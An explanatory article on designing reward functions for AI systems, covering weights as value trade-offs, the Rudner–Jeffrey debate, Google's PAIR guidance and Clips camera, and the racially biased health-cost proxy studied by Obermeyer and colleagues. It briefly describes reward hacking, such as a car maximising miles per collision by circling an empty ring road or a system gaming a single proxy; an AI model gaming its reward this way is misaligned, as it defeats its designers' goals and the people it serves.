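# Designing a reward function: choosing what to reward, weighing harms and checking the result against human work

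## What a reward function is, and why choosing one is a value decision

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does or brings about. During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system to raise its total score, so the system comes to do whatever the rule scores well. Engineers write such rules, under several names, for medical classifiers, loan models, self-driving cars, video recommendations and chatbots. Whoever writes one also decides how bad each kind of mistake is and how much harm a given benefit is worth.

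The most precise vocabulary for this subject comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards it receives for its actions.

### The terms, in one taxi ride

An automated taxi drives a passenger to a railway station. Its reward function gives 50 points for arriving and deducts 1 point for each minute on the road and 1 point for each dollar of tolls. The car's policy is its rule for choosing actions, such as turning or braking, in each situation. One complete ride is a trajectory, and the sum of the points over the ride is its return. A ride through side streets takes 20 minutes and has no tolls, so its return is 50 − 20 = 30. The motorway takes 14 minutes and costs $4, so its return is 50 − 14 − 4 = 32, and training pushes the policy towards the motorway.

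*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) puts the same relations in symbols. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) depends on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. The return *G*(τ) of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards. Traffic varies from day to day, so a single policy π produces different rides, and its score *J*(π) = E[*G*(τ)] is the average return over those rides. Learning algorithms search for the policy with the highest *J*.

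The taxi's formula counts minutes and dollars because a computer can measure both. A designer who also cares about a passenger's discomfort, which a computer cannot measure, needs a proxy, or measurable stand-in. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use a satisfaction score for discomfort and peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for collision avoidance. In a sense the whole formula is a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the "true" reward, which expresses everything the designer prefers and is too complex for anyone to write down exactly, from the approximation on which the system trains. Both functions in that paper depend only on outcomes and not on how the system reached them. The formula of Knox and colleagues also takes the action as an input, so it can penalise the way the system acted.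 Choosing between these two kinds of reward is already a small ethical decision, since a reward based only on outcomes gives an honest success and a dishonest one the same score.

Other fields use different names for a reward. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as cancer and no cancer, trains on a loss. Karaca (2021) explains in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* that the loss function compares each prediction with the known correct answer and returns a number, and the algorithm searches for the settings that make the average of those numbers smallest. Minimising a loss is the same as maximising its negative, so a loss is a reward with the sign reversed, for a task one step long. Control engineers minimise a cost, which also becomes a reward when multiplied by −1. A language model's grader reads a finished answer and returns a score, and training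 makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, or a list of criteria with points attached. All three use the same mathematics to push a system towards a better number, but they differ in where the number comes from.

### How a formula becomes a value judgement

Giving every ride a return ranks the rides from best to worst, along with the policies that produce them. Knox and colleagues point out that a different formula will usually give a different ranking and different best policies, so even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it maximises. A value judgement, in the ordinary sense, ranks one result above another, and a reward function does this for every pair of results the system might bring about. The rules of chess already settle which results are better, but nobody has settled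 this for driving on a public road. The people with a stake in a drive include passengers, the taxi company, the manufacturer, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and residents along the route, and they would not all rank the same rides the same way.

The order also covers results that the designer never thought about. The taxi's formula has no term for pedestrians. If the side streets run past a school, and taking them at closing time saves half a minute, the car gains half a point and loses nothing. Knox and colleagues, quoting an earlier paper by Amodei and others, write that leaving an attribute out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Their own example is a car that is rewarded for progress, with no term for the passenger's experience, and learns to accelerate and brake hard. An omitted outcome has a weight of zero, so training will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain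 in reward.

An outcome left out of the formula can still affect the reward through a term that changes with it. Shi and Knox therefore let a designer drop an outcome when the remaining terms already account for everything that causes it. An omitted outcome has no effect on the reward only when no remaining term stands in for it.

The designer must also choose the weights, which set how much each outcome counts against the others. The reward is usually a sum of terms, each multiplied by its weight: *R* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. Suppose the taxi's designer adds a penalty of 1,000 points for a collision. One collision now equals 1,000 minutes of passengers' time, a little under 17 hours. A change of policy that saves one minute on each of 1,001 rides and causes one extra collision raises the total by a point, so training will favour it. The designer may find this appalling and raise the penalty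 to a million. That is better, but the reward still trades collisions for time, now at a million minutes each. In general, one unit of a harm with weight *w*ₕ cancels out *w*ₕ/*w*ᵦ units of a benefit with weight *w*ᵦ.

Shi and Knox note that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any ranking, so only the proportions among them matter. A reward with *n* terms therefore involves *n* − 1 free choices, each of which can be read as a rate of exchange. Small changes in a rate can reverse a decision. If the taxi's designer doubles the weight on tolls, the motorway's return falls to 28 and the car takes the side streets.

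Setting all the weights equal is still a value decision. It treats one unit of each quantity as worth one unit of any other, and the units are arbitrary. If a designer records the ride in seconds instead of minutes and leaves every weight at 1, time counts sixty times as much relative to tolls.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, argues that adding the terms into a single total destroys the relative order of the objectives, and proposes keeping them ranked instead. A strict ranking removes the exchange rate between objectives, but it requires a stronger judgement, that no saving of time, however large, justifies any added risk of a crash. A car that followed this rule exactly would stay parked, because driving always adds some risk. If the designer allows a limited amount of risk, they are again trading harm against benefit.

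### Rudner, Jeffrey and systems that act on their own output

Philosophers of science debated a similar point about scientists in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of some toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug would be morally graver. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements in their capacity as scientists.

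He added that scientists who ignore these decisions still make them, only "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". A modern example comes from research on driving, where Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had arrived at their published reward functions. Researchers described the process for eight papers, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory. Each time, this process set a trade-off between collisions and progress, possibly without anyone asking whether it was defensible.

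Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis means weighing consequences, as Rudner claimed, then scientists should not accept hypotheses. They should instead report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to those who will act on it. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. Evidence good enough for the monkey may not be good enough for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch acceptable or unacceptable once and for all cannot serve both. Using the strictest standard does not solve the problem, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake.

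He had in mind a short calculation. Someone thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, and rates an afternoon's skating as good as a soaking is bad. The sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, which is positive, so the rational choice is to skate. If the same person rates the soaking five times as bad, the sum is 4 − 5 = −1, and the rational choice is to stay ashore. The odds are the same in both cases, and an expert on ice can supply them without knowing how much the skater minds getting wet.

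Rudner anticipated this reply and wrote that to report a probability of *p* is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his view does not much resemble ordinary science, where textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

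Jeffrey's division of labour needs a person who takes the probability, adds the stakes and decides. A reinforcement-learning policy leaves no room for that person, because it is a rule for acting. When the shape ahead might be a child, the taxi either brakes or keeps going without first giving anyone an estimate of how likely that is.

Some classifiers close the gap in the same way. Karaca works through a textbook example in which a bank's model multiplies an applicant's income, savings and other details by weights, compares the sum with a threshold, and accepts or rejects the application without giving a probability. The costs of the two possible errors, refusing a customer who would have repaid and accepting one who will not, enter during training. A different ratio between these costs yields different weights and a different threshold from the same data, so a bank inclined to take risks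 and a bank that prizes security end up with different models. The programmer need not share the bank's values, but someone has to turn them into numbers before the model exists. Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian could not each apply their own stakes to such a model's output, because one set of stakes has already shaped it.

Jeffrey's reply still holds where a person makes the final decision. Many classifiers report a probability, which a doctor can weigh against the consequences of a missed cancer for the patient. Karaca also keeps part of Jeffrey's division, treating whether a model's predictions match the correct answers in a test set as a question of fact and whether the match is good enough for the intended use as a question of values.

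Researchers still dispute how far values reach into the rest of machine learning. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that people who confine values to the data and the final decision overlook value-laden design choices inside the program. Sterkenburg replies in *Values in Machine Learning*, a December 2025 preprint, that some arguments of this kind are too hasty, since designers also choose algorithms for reasons that concern only the quality of the inference. He agrees, though, that values unrelated to that quality inevitably come in. Reward design is an easier case and avoids most of this dispute, because designers can't use a theory of inference to decide how many minutes a collision is worth.

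### The advice to Google's design teams

Product teams received the argument as practical advice. In 2017 Jess Holbrook and Josh Lovejoy, who worked on user experience in Google's research and machine intelligence group, published seven steps for designing with machine learning, which IoT For All's *Human-Centered Design for Machine Learning* reprints. Designers start from a problem that people actually have, ask how a human expert would do the task, and by the fourth step consider the consequences of errors. Holbrook and Lovejoy write that errors that are equal to the system affect people differently. In their example, a filter separates humans from internet trolls, and a person it labels a troll may be far more offended than a troll it labels a person.

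Holbrook also co-led PAIR, Google's People + AI Research initiative, according to Google Design's *Design Is [Smart]*, a page for a talk that the two men gave. In 2019 PAIR published the *People + AI Guidebook*, later revised, which has a chapter on the reward function. PAIR uses the term broadly, as another name for an objective or loss function. Its central advice is to weigh false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (missed cases) deliberately rather than count them the same. For a fire alarm, missing a fire is much worse than ringing for nothing. A song recommender's false positives matter less, because the listener can skip the song.

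PAIR also wants at least the UX, product and engineering teams to design the reward function together. It asks them to imagine the user's hundredth or thousandth day with the product as well as the first, and to consider what would happen to users, their friends and family, and society if the system optimised the reward perfectly. Taking people to the best web page for a search passes that test, but holding their attention all day may not.

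This advice comes from practice, and the chapter does not compare teams that followed it with teams that did not. The argument for it is that if the weights express values, an engineer who chooses them alone is deciding for other people, often without knowing how an error affects them. By the same reasoning, the three professions are a bare minimum, since all of them normally work for the company that sells the product. PAIR tells teams to seek input from a diverse set of users early and to talk to any stakeholders whom the product turns out to harm. *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, which takes up Holbrook's first step, also includes people who never use the system, such as a traveller whom an airport's face-recognition camera catches in the background, or the people whose photographs trained it.

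The designer starts by describing how a person does the task now. The core steps, which come from Shi and Knox, are to list the objectives, find measurable outcomes for them, choose which outcomes enter the formula, and set the weights. When nobody can state the weights outright, designers can infer them from people's choices. The designer then tests the reward against human judgement before training, and compares the system's work with a person's afterwards. Once the system is in use, the designer watches for reward hacking, where the system earns high scores in ways nobody wanted, and corrects the formula.

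## Describe how a person does the task

People already do most of the tasks that designers want an AI system to take over, and they have working answers to the questions a reward function must settle. Someone who sorts patients' messages knows which ones matter and roughly how bad each mistake is, even if she has never put it into words. In the article that IoT For All reprints, Holbrook and Lovejoy give product teams three exercises for getting at this knowledge:

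1. Describe how a theoretical human expert would do the task today.
2. Say how you would respond to the expert, so that they do better next time, after each of the four possible outcomes: a hit, a correct rejection, a false alarm and a miss.
3. Say what the user would want the expert to assume.

A few minutes on each, they write, will bring out what people automatically expect of the product.

### An invented example: the clinic nurse

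Suppose a nurse at a clinic sorts 1,000 patient messages a day, 20 of them urgent, and the clinic wants an AI system to do the sorting.

The nurse reads each message and, if it mentions a symptom, opens the patient's record, because a headache means something different in a person who had surgery last week. Urgent messages go straight to the doctor on duty. The rest go into a queue, which the clinic answers within two days. Sometimes she can't tell whether a message is urgent. For example, a woman writes that she took two of her tablets by mistake this morning, and her record lists both a vitamin and a heart medicine. The nurse rings her to ask which tablets she means. If nobody picks up, the nurse treats the message as urgent. Another patient's message is just as unclear because he has muddled the date of his appointment, but she doesn't ring him, since it belongs in the queue whatever he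 meant. She asks for clarification when the answer could change what she does and can arrive in time.

This description gives the designer the inputs (the message and the record), the available actions, and the results that follow from them. It also shows that the nurse can ring the patient as well as mark the message "urgent" or "routine", an option that a quick sketch of the job would miss. If the designer lets the system choose only between "urgent" and "routine", it can't learn to ring the patient, whatever weights the reward uses. The reward also needs a penalty for each call, because calls take up the nurse's and the patient's time, and without one the system may ring far more patients than it needs to. The reward should give no points for the steps themselves, because a system that got a point for opening a record would open all of them.

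The doctor's responses to the four outcomes might look like this.

| What the nurse did | How the doctor responds | What goes into the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hit: sent on an urgent message | Thanks her and asks what gave it away | A large benefit, because the patient gets help sooner |
| Correct rejection: queued a routine message | Says nothing | Close to zero |
| False alarm: sent on a routine message | Explains what would have settled it, and asks her to keep sending doubtful ones | A small cost, a few minutes of the doctor's time |
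| Miss: queued an urgent message | Drops everything, rings the patient, and goes over the case with her the same day | A large cost, the harm from up to two days' delay |

The responses give each outcome a sign and a rough order of size, but no numbers. The designer also has to adapt them for a learning algorithm. When we correct a colleague, we consider how she will take it, and the doctor is gentle about false alarms partly so that the nurse won't become afraid to report. An algorithm has no feelings to hurt, so the designer should count the minutes lost to a false alarm and ignore the doctor's tact. A colleague also hears the reason for a correction, which a reward can't convey because it is only a number. If the doctor says that last week's blood test would have settled the matter, the designer should show the system blood tests, since changing a weight would not help.

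Asking what the nurse should assume reveals expectations that nobody would list as goals. Patients want her to assume that they may be playing a symptom down, and that someone who begins by apologising for the bother can still be seriously ill. They expect her to keep what they write private. A patient who has heard nothing by evening may conclude that a nurse has read the message and found nothing wrong, when it is still in the queue. A reward that counts only sorting errors would leave out that harm. Some of these assumptions become terms in the reward. Others work better as limits on what the system may do (it never shows a message to an employer) or as defaults for missing information (it treats a message as urgent if nobody answers the phone).

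### Watching people work

Because the first exercise is called "theoretical", a team can answer it without watching anyone do the job. The team may then describe the job as the manual describes it, so the answers need checking against real work.

Google PAIR suggests that the team map the existing workflow by walking through how people do the task now, noting which steps are necessary, and marking those a system could take over or help with. At the clinic, the map would run from when a message arrives to when the patient gets an answer, and would include the phone calls, which the message log doesn't record.

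To draw the map, researchers watch people at work and question them as they go, a method called contextual inquiry. Google PAIR's *User Needs + Defining Success* worksheet provides questions for this. One is which tasks people would teach first if they were training a new coworker for a similar role, and the answer is a fair guide to what they think matters most. Another is how often they repeat the action they just took, from hourly to annually. The designer can use the answers to predict which situations will be scarce in the training data, though a yearly emergency may still deserve a heavy weight. Researchers also ask which duties, if any, people would give to a human assistant, to learn which parts of the job they are willing to give up.

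Researchers using the worksheet do not ask people outright what they want from AI, and some evidence suggests this is wise. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, interviewed a user researcher who had asked users where they would like machine intelligence and learned little. This interviewee preferred to find out what was painful about the work and then look for places where a model might fit.

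A Wizard of Oz test lets people react to a system that doesn't exist yet. The team builds only the screen, and a hidden colleague types the replies or picks the recommendations while the participant believes a machine is doing it. The researchers watch what the participant comes to believe about the machine and how that changes their behaviour. Holbrook and Lovejoy also ask participants to bring their own photos, contact lists or film recommendations, after explaining how the team will use the data and when it will delete them. The hidden colleague can make mistakes on purpose, such as recommending the wrong film, and see how much the participant minds. People react more truthfully to an error about their own life than to one in made-up data, so this is one of the few ways to learn how much an error would matter to users before building the system. A capable colleague will make fewer and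 more sensible errors than a model, though, so the team has to plan the blunders.

The team writes down what it has learnt as assumptions of the form "for these users in this situation, we assume they'll prefer this and not that", and tests them with a rough prototype. It also hires a few subject experts, whom Holbrook and Lovejoy call Content Specialists, to choose examples from real users' data for another round of tests. The specialists wait until after these tests to assemble a portfolio of what the system should produce, which guides the collection and labelling of training data.

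### Google Clips

Much of this advice came from work on Google Clips, a $250 camera that owners placed around the home and that chose when to film. In Google Design's *The UX of AI*, Lovejoy writes that parents take huge numbers of photos and never go back to sort them, so the team had no record of which moments people valued and nothing to train on. This led him to ask how an expert would do the task. He reasoned that an AI could not do a task that no human could do, and that the team could learn from an expert's methods what data to collect and how to label them. A wedding photographer seemed the nearest match. He advertised for photographers and recruited a documentary filmmaker, a photojournalist and a fine arts photographer.

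Together they gathered footage from people on the team and discussed what makes a moment memorable, including depth of field, dramatic lighting, storytelling and the rule of thirds, which places the subject off-centre. The team assumed that a model shown footage everyone found beautiful would learn to find more. Lovejoy compares this to teaching English to a two-year-old by reading Shakespeare aloud. Photographers who discuss lighting take for granted that the lens cap is off and nobody's thumb is in the way. A learning algorithm has no such background knowledge and, unless someone directs it otherwise, treats everything in an example as equally important. The examples had to be consistent with one another, and every frame had to show what the model was meant to learn.

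The team broke the photographers' judgement into simpler parts. It trained models to recognise worthless footage, such as a hand over the lens, the inside of a pocket or purse, blur, and sudden movement. Ruling these out raised the general quality of the clips considerably. It also trained models on stability, sharpness and framing, the last because a face detector responds as strongly to a face at the edge of the picture as to one in the middle. To teach continuity, it contrasted a clip in which Lovejoy's younger son stays in the shot throughout with one in which his older son is in frame and in focus for about 5% of the time. The camera judged who was familiar by how much time people spent near it and how consistently they appeared. To replace a photographer's sense that there are enough pictures of this child for now, the team used the time since the last clip, changes in colour, and which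 familiar people were present. The value of a clip therefore depended on the clips the camera already had, which a designer who scored clips one at a time would have missed.

In *Automatic Photography with Google Clips*, Agarwala (2018), who led the team working on content, describes how footage was scored. Photographers and video editors first picked the best segments from thousands of videos. Their picks gave the algorithm examples of good footage but no scale from perfect to terrible. The team therefore cut videos into short segments, showed people random pairs and asked which they preferred. People were very consistent when choosing between two segments and less so when giving a segment a score. The team collected over 50 million of these choices, on footage from more than 1,000 videos, and used them to compute a quality score for every point in a video.

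Google's image recognition software could identify more than 27,000 objects, concepts and actions, and the photographers next chose the few hundred that they thought most relevant to whether a picture is interesting. Engineers added the ones that correlated best with the quality scores. A model then scored each frame from its contents and averaged the scores across a segment, and training adjusted it to give a higher score to the segment that people preferred. Finally, the team added bonuses for familiar faces, smiles and pets, and in a later release for hugs, kisses, jumping and dancing. These bonuses are the most explicit value judgement in the design, because the team chose them directly instead of inferring them from the 50 million choices.

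The two accounts differ slightly on composition. Agarwala writes that the team did not try to teach Clips about composition, colour balance or light, while Lovejoy lists framing among the things the team trained it on. Neither writer says the camera learned the rule of thirds. They may mean different things, since keeping a face away from the edge is very different from composing a picture.

The team also had to decide which errors mattered more. Google Design's *Control and Simplicity in the Age of AI*, by the product's design lead, Gabe Clapper, explains that the team designed the camera to offer more clips than people would keep. Owners could discard a dull clip with one swipe to the left, but nobody could recover a moment that the camera had failed to film. The owners' assumptions caused more trouble. One man set the camera up while he washed the dishes, apparently trusting its intelligence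 to make something of the scene, and got a loop of himself scrubbing a pan. Google added instructions on where to point the camera and a shutter button for people who worried about missing something. On its help page, Google told owners that Clips gets "more" but not "all", and that they should press the button for any moment they definitely wanted.

Google stopped selling Clips in October 2019. According to Engadget's *Google discontinues Clips, the AI-powered camera you forgot about* (2019), users had called it unpredictable and unreliable. MobileSyrup's *Google has discontinued its AI-powered Clips camera* suggests that the price hurt it too, so we can't judge the scoring by the product's failure. The failure does point to a weakness in the original comparison. A photographer at a wedding walks about, crouches and looks for a better angle, while Clips stayed where its owner left it, and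 Agarwala concedes that a person still had to aim it at something interesting. Much of the experts' skill may have been in this moving and aiming, which Clips didn't do. A team that describes an expert's work should mark which parts the system will perform.

### Who counts as an expert

Lovejoy hired professionals, but parents know better than any photojournalist which of their child's expressions they will want to see again in ten years. Researchers often don't explain whom they count as an expert. Díaz and Smith (*What Makes An Expert?*, 2024) reviewed 112 papers on building machine learning systems that mention experts or non-experts in their titles. In 51 of them, the researchers gave no explicit criteria for who qualified, and for 29 papers Díaz and Smith could not work out a definition even from the study's details. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students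 and an undergraduate. When researchers did give a basis, it was usually a degree, a certificate or a job.

Experts also tend to join late, most often to supply or label data. Díaz and Smith found only 4 instances in which experts helped decide what the system should predict and how people should use it, the stage at which they could say that a reward is aimed at the wrong thing. Because the review searched titles, and only in English, it is better evidence of a general pattern than of an exact rate.

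The choice of expert can change what the system learns. Díaz and Smith describe an earlier study in which social work students and local community members labelled tweets that might predict offline violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, even though the students had professional training and the community members had coached them for the task. If a student labelled a tweet harmless and a community member labelled it a threat, a system would learn opposite things from the two labels. Nobody established how much such differences changed the resulting model.

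At the clinic, the nurse knows what an urgent message usually looks like. The doctor knows what happened to the patients whose urgent messages the nurse missed. A patient with a long illness knows how their own writing changes when something is really wrong. If the three disagree about a message, either they differ over values or the nurse lacks information, and the designer should find out which before using anyone's answer as a label. PAIR advises that teams ideally automate a task when the people who do it agree on the correct way, and build tools to assist those people when they disagree.

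### What people want to hand over

Even where experts agree, people may not want a machine to do the task. PAIR expects them to keep doing a task themselves when they enjoy it, when the stakes are high, when they feel personally responsible for it, or when they know what they want but can't explain it. Preferences that people can't explain are also hard to write as a reward formula.

Lubars and Tan tested such preferences in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019). They listed 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to cleaning the house, and asked people in the United States how much of a task they would give to an AI, on a scale from 1 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). Half the respondents imagined doing the task themselves and half imagined asking someone else to do it. The most common answer in both groups was 2, where the person leads and the AI assists. None of the 100 tasks averaged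 3.5 or more, which Lubars and Tan counted as a preference for full automation.

People's willingness to delegate a task correlated most strongly with their trust in the machine's ability (0.52 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else). They were less willing to delegate tasks that need social skill or creativity. Motivation mattered in some comparisons. Willingness to delegate averaged 3.0 for scheduling a business meeting and 1.8 for reading a bedtime story to one's child, though people rated the meeting as riskier. Across the whole survey, however, neither motivation nor risk had a statistically significant link with delegation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests.

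These figures are weak evidence about any single task. Each version of a task had at most five answers, all from workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and respondents often disagreed. The survey is also seven years old, and if the answers depend on trust in a machine's ability, they have probably shifted as machines improved. The question is worth asking again for each new product, because the answer changes the reward. For example, if the nurse makes the final decision and the system only suggests what order to read in, a false alarm takes her a few seconds and never reaches the doctor.

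### What teams do with the advice

Yildirim and colleagues studied how such guidance works in practice by interviewing 31 designers, researchers and product managers from 23 teams at 14 organisations, all of whom had used PAIR's guidebook. Many used it for purposes other than the main ones intended: to educate themselves, to give designers and engineers a common vocabulary, or to win an argument by pointing to a published principle. Eleven of the teams had written their own guidelines and used the guidebook as a benchmark.

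One product manager told the interviewers about a data science team whose assigned metric was "time to last result". The team was to predict when a search had loaded every relevant result, so that the search could stop. User research then showed that people looked at the first three results and didn't care whether the rest were still loading. The team might have learned this before building anything by watching someone search for half an hour.

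Participants generally believed that the guidebook had improved their products, but several had trouble measuring the effect, and the study did not measure it. Yildirim and colleagues recruited people who already used the guidebook, about half of them at Google itself. Two of the researchers had worked on the guidelines, although neither did the interviews. No engineers or data scientists took part. Because these participants were likely to favour the guidebook, their complaints are more informative than their praise. Their main complaint was that help came too late. They wanted support in finding the right problem, but got advice on improving a design they already had. Some said that their projects already included machine learning when they joined. Of the 20 who were not managers, only three had helped to collect the data that first trained their system, so most of them began describing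 the user's task after someone else had decided what the model would learn.

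## Choose which outcomes to reward

A team that has watched the clinic's nurse at work will have a long list of things people want from the job, such as answering quickly, interrupting the doctor only when necessary, reading the record first and keeping messages private. Some of these are goals, others are only ways of reaching a goal, and few are stated as numbers. The designer has to separate the goals from the means, find something measurable for each goal, and decide which measurements go into the reward function.

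### From objectives to measurements

In Shi and Knox's method, the designer first lists every objective of the task and asks why each one matters. If the answer is another objective, the designer adds it to the list and asks why it matters too. The designer stops when the objectives that remain, which Shi and Knox call fundamental, cover the original list well enough. The approach comes from Ralph Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), which advises people to work out what they value before looking at their options.

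| Objectives as first listed | Fundamental objective | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

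Most of the first column describes ways of driving, and the second column gives the reasons for them. If a car loses points for entering traffic, it will avoid a busy road even when that road is the fastest way to the station. If it loses points for each second of travel instead, it will take the busy road when that saves time.

The method has no exact stopping point. A passenger wants a short ride so she can catch a train, and she wants to catch it so she can see her family. A designer who keeps asking why will end up at happiness, which a car can't measure. A sensible place to stop is the last objective that the system can affect and somebody can measure.

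The third column lists proxies, and the one for collisions is weak. A crash causes a large spike in acceleration, but so does an emergency stop that saves a child, and knocking over a cyclist at low speed may barely cause one. Shi and Knox suggest remedies for three common problems. If an objective has no measurable proxy, the designer splits it into more concrete parts. If nobody can observe the proxy during training, the designer measures one of its causes instead. If a system could game a single proxy, the designer uses several, chosen so that raising all of them at once requires roughly the behaviour people wanted.

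Under one definition, a set of measurements "captures" an objective if some calculation on the measurements approximates the objective sufficiently. The definition includes no test of sufficiency, and a proxy can do well on the usual tests and still direct help to the wrong people.

### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, where they could compare its scores with patients' medical records and bills.

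The health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme. That benefit is hard to estimate for a particular person, so they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most. The developers then trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs as a measure of need. Both substitutions looked reasonable, but they left the algorithm predicting costs instead of benefit.

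The main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

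The gap arose because unequal access to care led the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. On average across the sample, Black patients cost 12% more per year than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) but had 58% more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20). They also made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. An algorithm that predicted these costs perfectly would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

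The algorithm passed over Black patients just below the threshold for extra help who were sicker than white patients just above it. NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the healthier white patients with these sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how selecting patients by illness would change who gets help, but it doesn't show that a retrained algorithm would produce the same result.

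The researchers also tried changing the target. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target. A target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. NIHCM reports that the researchers judged improvements by how much they narrowed the gap in chronic conditions between Black patients and others with the same risk score. The new target is still a proxy, because a count of recorded conditions will miss any undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor.

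*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that ordinary validation would not have caught the original mistake, because cost would have looked reliable and well measured and the model would have passed. The algorithm predicted cost well, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it did so equally well for both groups. That paper compares total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets, using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. It reports that this sample was enough to find the least biased of the three, so a team may be able to compare targets before it builds the full system.

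*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The manufacturer's check partly addresses that concern for this product. The same mechanism can operate outside medicine. A video service makes a similar substitution when it rewards hours watched instead of satisfaction. Designers can look for the problem by comparing the proxy with the goal it represents, separately for each group the system affects.

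### A cheap set that covers the rest

By this stage the designer usually has more measurements than the reward needs. Each one takes resources to collect, and many overlap because one outcome causes another. Shi and Knox draw the candidate outcomes as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They give each candidate a number for the resources it takes to measure, and mark the ones the reward must cover. The reward covers an outcome if it includes that outcome, or if the diagram shows causes for it and the reward covers all of them. The designer wants to cover every marked outcome with the lowest total.

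Suppose that taxi passengers' satisfaction depends on jerk, trip duration and cabin temperature, and that the reward must account for satisfaction and duration. Surveying passengers costs 10 units, and measuring each of the other three variables costs 1. Rewarding satisfaction and duration directly costs 11. Rewarding jerk, duration and temperature costs 3 and covers both outcomes, because those three account for everything in the diagram that affects satisfaction. If the designer drops temperature to save another unit, the reward no longer covers satisfaction, and the car can let the cabin get too cold without losing any reward.

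Larger diagrams need an algorithm. Shi and Knox prove that a selection covers the marked outcomes exactly when it blocks every path of arrows from a first cause to a marked outcome. If the arrows are pipes carrying water, and each measurement is a valve that costs as much to close as the measurement costs to collect, then the cheapest selection is the cheapest set of valves that stops the water. Mathematicians have known how to solve this problem since the 1950s, and standard algorithms do it efficiently.

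The proof takes the diagram as given, and Shi and Knox assume that experts, or possibly software, can work out what causes what. They also have to remove loops. Trip time and collisions affect each other, so they keep only the arrow from trip time, which the designer can measure first. For designers who don't know all the costs or causes, they suggest a rougher procedure that starts with the marked outcomes and replaces the expensive ones with cheaper causes until the total fits the budget.

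The paper presents a method and proofs but no experiments or user tests. Shi and Knox intend the method for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning, but it isn't yet known whether those people can draw a usable diagram.

Covering can also work against the first step. Asking "why" moves the designer from causes to ends, but looking for a cover that is easy to measure can lead back to causes. The taxi in the example is rewarded only for a quick, smooth ride at the right temperature, not for satisfied passengers. If passengers also care about the car's smell and the diagram leaves it out, the taxi won't be trained to account for it, whereas a passenger survey would have picked it up.

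### Missing and duplicated outcomes

A reward based on a figure that regulators and companies already collect may leave out most of what matters. California requires companies to report each collision involving a self-driving car, and people sometimes use these reports to calculate miles per collision. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that matter in driving and note that this figure covers only two of them, the distance travelled and a count of bad events. A car trained to maximise miles per collision could score very well by driving round an empty ring road all night, because the figure doesn't measure whether the car takes anyone where they want to go.

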